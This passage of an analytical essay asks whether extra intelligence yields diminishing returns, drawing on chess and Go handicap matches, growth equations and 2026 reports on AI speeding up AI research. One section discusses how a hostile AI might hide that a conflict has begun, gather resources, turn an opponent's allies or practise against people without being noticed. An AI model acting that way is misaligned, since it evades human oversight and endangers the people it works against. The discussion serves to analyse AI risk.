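The available Go evidence neither supports nor refutes this. One participant in the discussion thought that KataGo, a leading Go engine, could give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game. KataGo's main developer put it closer to two at tournament time limits. These figures can't show whether the better player can overcome a larger handicap in Go or in chess, because nobody knows how to compare two stones on a board with 361 points to a knight in chess.

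KataGo also isn't a fair comparison for Leela's handicap versions. It was prepared for unequal opponents mainly by a share of training games in which one side could search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides were given that information. The developer believes top human players are better than KataGo at giving more than six stones to much weaker opponents, although KataGo is stronger from an even start. It plays too "honestly", without accounting for what weaker humans find difficult. Leela had the same fault before it was retrained.

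A better test would put engines on both sides. Gwern suggested measuring how much extra computing power makes up for a missing piece. Repeating that measurement on Go boards of different sizes would separate the effect of game length from the other differences between Go and chess. For now, the best support for Gwern's mechanism comes from chess. In the queen-for-knight challenge, humans needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, and they often failed to win endgames when they were still a piece ahead.

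### What a missing piece can stand for

Playing without a queen is a reasonable stand-in for facing an opponent with a large, visible lead in resources, once a fight has started and neither side can change the rules. Miles's claim is false under those conditions, because even a far better player can start too far behind to win. The matches also suggest that people will tend to misjudge how large a handicap a better player can overcome, especially if they rely on a system that wasn't designed for unequal contests.

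Chess leaves out much of what could decide a conflict with an AI. A chess engine can't hide that the game has begun, gather more pieces beforehand, persuade the opponent's pieces to switch sides or refuse to play. Several readers told titotal that an outmatched AI would use tactics like these instead of fighting, and that catching it early would itself require outwitting it. Chess players also take turns, so an engine's speed helps it only by leaving the human short of time. Outside chess, the faster side could act many times before the slower one responded.

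The matches also leave out disadvantages that a hostile AI would face. The organisers barred the humans from using engines, whereas people facing a hostile AI would presumably use other AI systems. titotal hopes that a less intelligent but controllable AI with more resources could defeat a cleverer one. That would be closer to a game between two strong engines, one of them a knight ahead. Kaufman thinks the handicap versions of Leela probably have a smaller advantage over normal engines when the opponent is a traditional engine than when it is a human or a program that imitates humans. Leela's developers could also test each version against the public and adjust it, and these games had reached a million by December 2025. An AI planning to overpower people could not practise against them that often without being noticed.

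## Do the returns seen in chess carry over to open-ended work?

Felten's real subject was machine design, an open-ended activity with no fixed best result, in which a better machine can help to build the next one. Writing for Princeton CITP, Felten turned the chess result into an equation for that process. Suppose that skill at designing machines rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, as chess ratings rose with the logarithm of computing power. Intelligence $I$ then grows at the rate

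$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\log I$$

and after a long time $T$ it has grown roughly in proportion to $T\log T$, which is barely faster than a straight line. With base-10 logarithms and $k=1$, a machine with an intelligence of 10 gains 1 unit per period, and a machine with an intelligence of a million gains 6. The second machine is 100,000 times as intelligent but improves only six times as fast, so growth has slowed from 10% per period to 0.0006%.

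Felten took the logarithm from chess. A more general equation leaves the strength of the feedback open:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC^{\varphi}$$

Here $C$ is research capability, and $\varphi$ measures how strongly extra capability speeds up further progress. If $C$ starts at 1 and $k$ is 0.1, it grows like this:

| $\varphi$ | Type of growth | After 10 periods | After 50 periods | After 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
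| 0 | Linear | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | Polynomial | 2.25 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 1.5 | Explosive | 4 | Infinite from period 20 | – |

For any $\varphi$ between 0 and 1, more capable researchers work faster, but less than proportionally, and growth is polynomial. Above 1, even the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. No physical quantity can become infinite, so an explosive solution means only that growth accelerates until something outside the equation stops it. Felten's curve is logarithmic, and a logarithm rises more slowly than any positive power, so the curve belongs just above the top row.

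We can't infer $\varphi$ from an Elo curve, partly because the choice of scale is disputed. A rating that climbs by 50 points a year gives $\varphi=0$, while the same history on Felten's exponentiated scale gives $\varphi=1$. The larger problem is that chess engines don't design their successors. Programmers and chipmakers supplied the improvements, and a stronger Stockfish did not make them any better at their work. Felten's graph plots skill against computing power, so it has no data on what extra intelligence achieves as an input, which is its role in the equation.

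### Would a bigger brain play better chess?

The rating gain from extra hardware also depends on the kind of mind using it. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, estimated that chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of hardware, but that people would gain roughly 300 with each doubling of brain size.

The human figure is a rough estimate based on correlations. Brain size varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10%, so doubling a brain means moving up about seven standard deviations. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about 1/3, so seven standard deviations of size correspond to a little over two of intelligence. Grace assumed that one standard deviation in chess skill is about 300 points and that intelligence accounts for half of the variation in skill. Under these assumptions, two standard deviations of intelligence are worth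 about 300 points.

Every step is open to doubt, and Grace called the correlations "problematic". Brain size and intelligence may be correlated partly because something else, such as good health, increases both. No one has a brain seven standard deviations above the average, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. If "half of the variation" means half of the variance, the correlation between intelligence and chess skill is about 0.7, and the estimate comes to about 400. One reader added that the best players may differ from the rest mainly in training.

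The engine figure is no more stable, since the gain from a doubling in Kominek's tests depended heavily on the program and on how much it could already search. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that brains scale better than engines, but it is a reason not to treat the slope for one chess program, at one point on its curve, as a general law about intelligence. Grace noted that chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner to world champion, and concluded that an AI could cross the human range faster if it scaled as brains might.

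### When small advantages add up

People who reject the chess argument reply that even if extra intelligence gives only a small edge, that edge can still decide a long contest. A side with a 51% chance of winning each round should lead by 2 rounds after 100, but luck typically moves the result by about 10 either way, so its chance of being ahead is about 58%, counting a tie as half. After 10,000 rounds, the expected lead is 200 and luck typically moves the result by only about 100, so the chance is about 98%. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root. The same effect raises the rating ceiling for longer chess games.

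An edge in growth is more powerful because it compounds. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 6% per period while the other grows by 5%, the first is 2.6 times as large after 100 periods and about 114 times as large after 500. Even if raising growth from 5% to 6% took ten times the intelligence, which would be a severe case of diminishing returns, the more intelligent side would end up far ahead.

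These calculations hold the edge constant for a very long time, and several things can prevent that:

- If the slower side copies everything the leader does ten periods later, the leader is never more than $1.06^{10}$, or 1.8, times as large.
- If neither side can grow beyond 100 times its starting size, the faster one gets there after about 79 periods and the slower one after about 94, and the lead disappears. (If they are competing for a single stock of resources, arriving first could instead be decisive.)
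- If outcomes are so unpredictable that skill raises the chance of winning a round only to 50.1%, it takes a million rounds to reach the same 98%. Wars and company strategies don't offer a million rounds.
- If a project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking only doubles its pace, unless better thinking also reduces the number of experiments it needs.

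Commenters on the forum LessWrong have debated whether the benefits of intelligence level off within the human range. One thought that the gap between people six standard deviations above average and those at three seemed smaller than the gap between those at three and everyone else. The writer accepted that the best scientists and chess players tend to be more than three standard deviations above average, but saw little or no benefit to being above that level in business and politics.

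Critics answered that there are too few such people to judge by. If intelligence follows a normal distribution, about ten million living people are at least three standard deviations above average, and fewer than ten are at least six above. One critic imagined ten people with an IQ of 190 who are all certain to reach the top, and ten million with an IQ of 145 who each have a 0.001% chance. Of the 110 people expected to reach the top, 100 would have the lower IQ, even though each person in the higher group was 100,000 times as likely to get there.

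The original writer replied that scarcity should affect science as much as business, yet only science seems to draw its leaders from so far up the intelligence scale. That is a fair point, but the evidence on business was thin. Critics listed a hand-picked sample of technology billionaires with excellent school test scores. In a related discussion, one side cited figures showing that chief executives average only about one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence, and the other recalled data in which each further standard deviation adds about the same amount of income. The average for chief executives mostly reflects how companies choose them. Measuring how much intelligence helps would require success rates at each level of ability. Test makers also fit IQ scores to a normal curve, so a score six standard deviations above the mean has little measured meaning.

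The evidence of large differences is better in research. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by Shockley in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. But the page also warns that such differences may come from learning or non-cognitive skills, and that they reveal little about how hard it is to improve an AI. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. We would expect the contrast between science and business if rivals can copy a successful product and luck decides many elections, while scientific results accumulate, but the contrast isn't evidence of what happens far above the human range.

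### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

AI systems have now gone beyond that range in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025, the headline news was still that AI had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder contrasts this with Go, where professionals can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, whereas mathematics is cumulative and theorems stay proved.

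Mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades, so these results are strong evidence that intelligence above the human level can still bring gains in open-ended work. They are weaker evidence about returns per unit of input. Each problem is either solved or not, so if many are about equally hard, a steady rise in ability will solve them within a short time. The number of solved problems could therefore jump even if returns to computing power were logarithmic.

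Cost estimates are available for one batch of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined an OpenAI release from October with results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, 63% of which were full solutions and 27% special cases. They put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, or $1,000 to $11,000 if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. This is cheap compared with years of a mathematician's salary, though it omits the cost of developing the model. It is also an average at one budget. Measuring the returns to computing power would require running the same problems at several budgets and comparing the numbers solved.

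Software tasks raise the same difficulty. A 2026 report from the AI evaluation group METR finds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One of METR's measures is a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In METR's earlier data, time horizons grew about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold a year before 2024.

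That growth could come from small gains in accuracy. Suppose a task consists of many steps and any error ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of completing 138. This is only an illustration, since real agents can correct some of their mistakes, but it shows how modest gains on short tasks can accompany rapid growth on long ones. Spending on these models also rose, so longer time horizons alone don't show whether returns improved.

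For METR's other November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate from Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

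METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to AI making progress 1.7 times as fast. "Reasoning" models also seem to have contributed. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up, apparently because of these models, whose trend was two to three times as steep as that of other models.

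According to the summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks that rivals could copy some of what put it ahead.

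Doubling progress can also take far more than double the labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the report, estimates how much labour METR's figure implies. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labour. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

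On these figures, a tenfold increase in effective labour doubles the pace of AI research. Returns clearly diminish, yet research accelerated because AI supplied the extra labour. Felten was right to expect diminishing returns in machine design, but they don't by themselves rule out an intelligence explosion. Whether one happens depends on whether each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to produce the next.

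### Estimates of returns to research effort

Growth economists have a way to make that comparison. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to several kinds of software, including Stockfish. With $A$ for the efficiency of the software and $R$ for research effort, their equation is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. The returns to research effort are $r=\lambda/\beta$. If AI does the research and effort grows in proportion to $A$, the equation turns into the earlier one with $\varphi = 1+\lambda-\beta$. Growth is therefore explosive when $r$ is above 1.

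For Stockfish, efficiency means how much less computing power a new version needs to play as well as an old one. This measure avoids much of the argument about Elo because computing power has a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that a program needs half as much. Stockfish's efficiency rose between 2013 and 2024, with a jump in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks.

Research effort is harder to measure. In steady growth, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Suppose, using invented numbers, that efficiency grows by 40% a year. If we measure effort by the number of people working on the leading engines, and that number grows by 50%, $r$ is 0.8. If we instead count everyone who works on game-playing programs, and that number grows by 20%, $r$ is 2. Erdil and colleagues warn about this choice between narrow and broad measures. They also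 report that in many domains no measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. An estimate of $r$ from chess engines is therefore better suited to Felten's question than an Elo graph, but too uncertain to answer it.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) found that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts $r$ above 1. If so, AI that fully automated its own development could become dramatically more capable within months on a fixed stock of computer chips. But they measured effort by the number of human researchers. Computing power for experiments was growing too, and if it produced some of the gains, their estimate of $r$ is too high. Eth and Davidson treat limited experiments and the months it takes to train a new model as the main obstacles.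 They think more efficient algorithms could ease both.

METR's findings at Anthropic count against the view that the first obstacle, a shortage of computing power for experiments, would cancel out almost any increase in labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that labour sped up while the growth of computing power did not, and progress still roughly doubled. The shortage could still limit progress later, and Davidson thinks a runaway acceleration "could go either way".

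Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so an AI company with a fixed stock of chips would never get the full benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this to weaken the case for such an explosion only slightly, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for growth in training runs to inflate the results much. Davidson wants companies to publish the measurements so others can check this.
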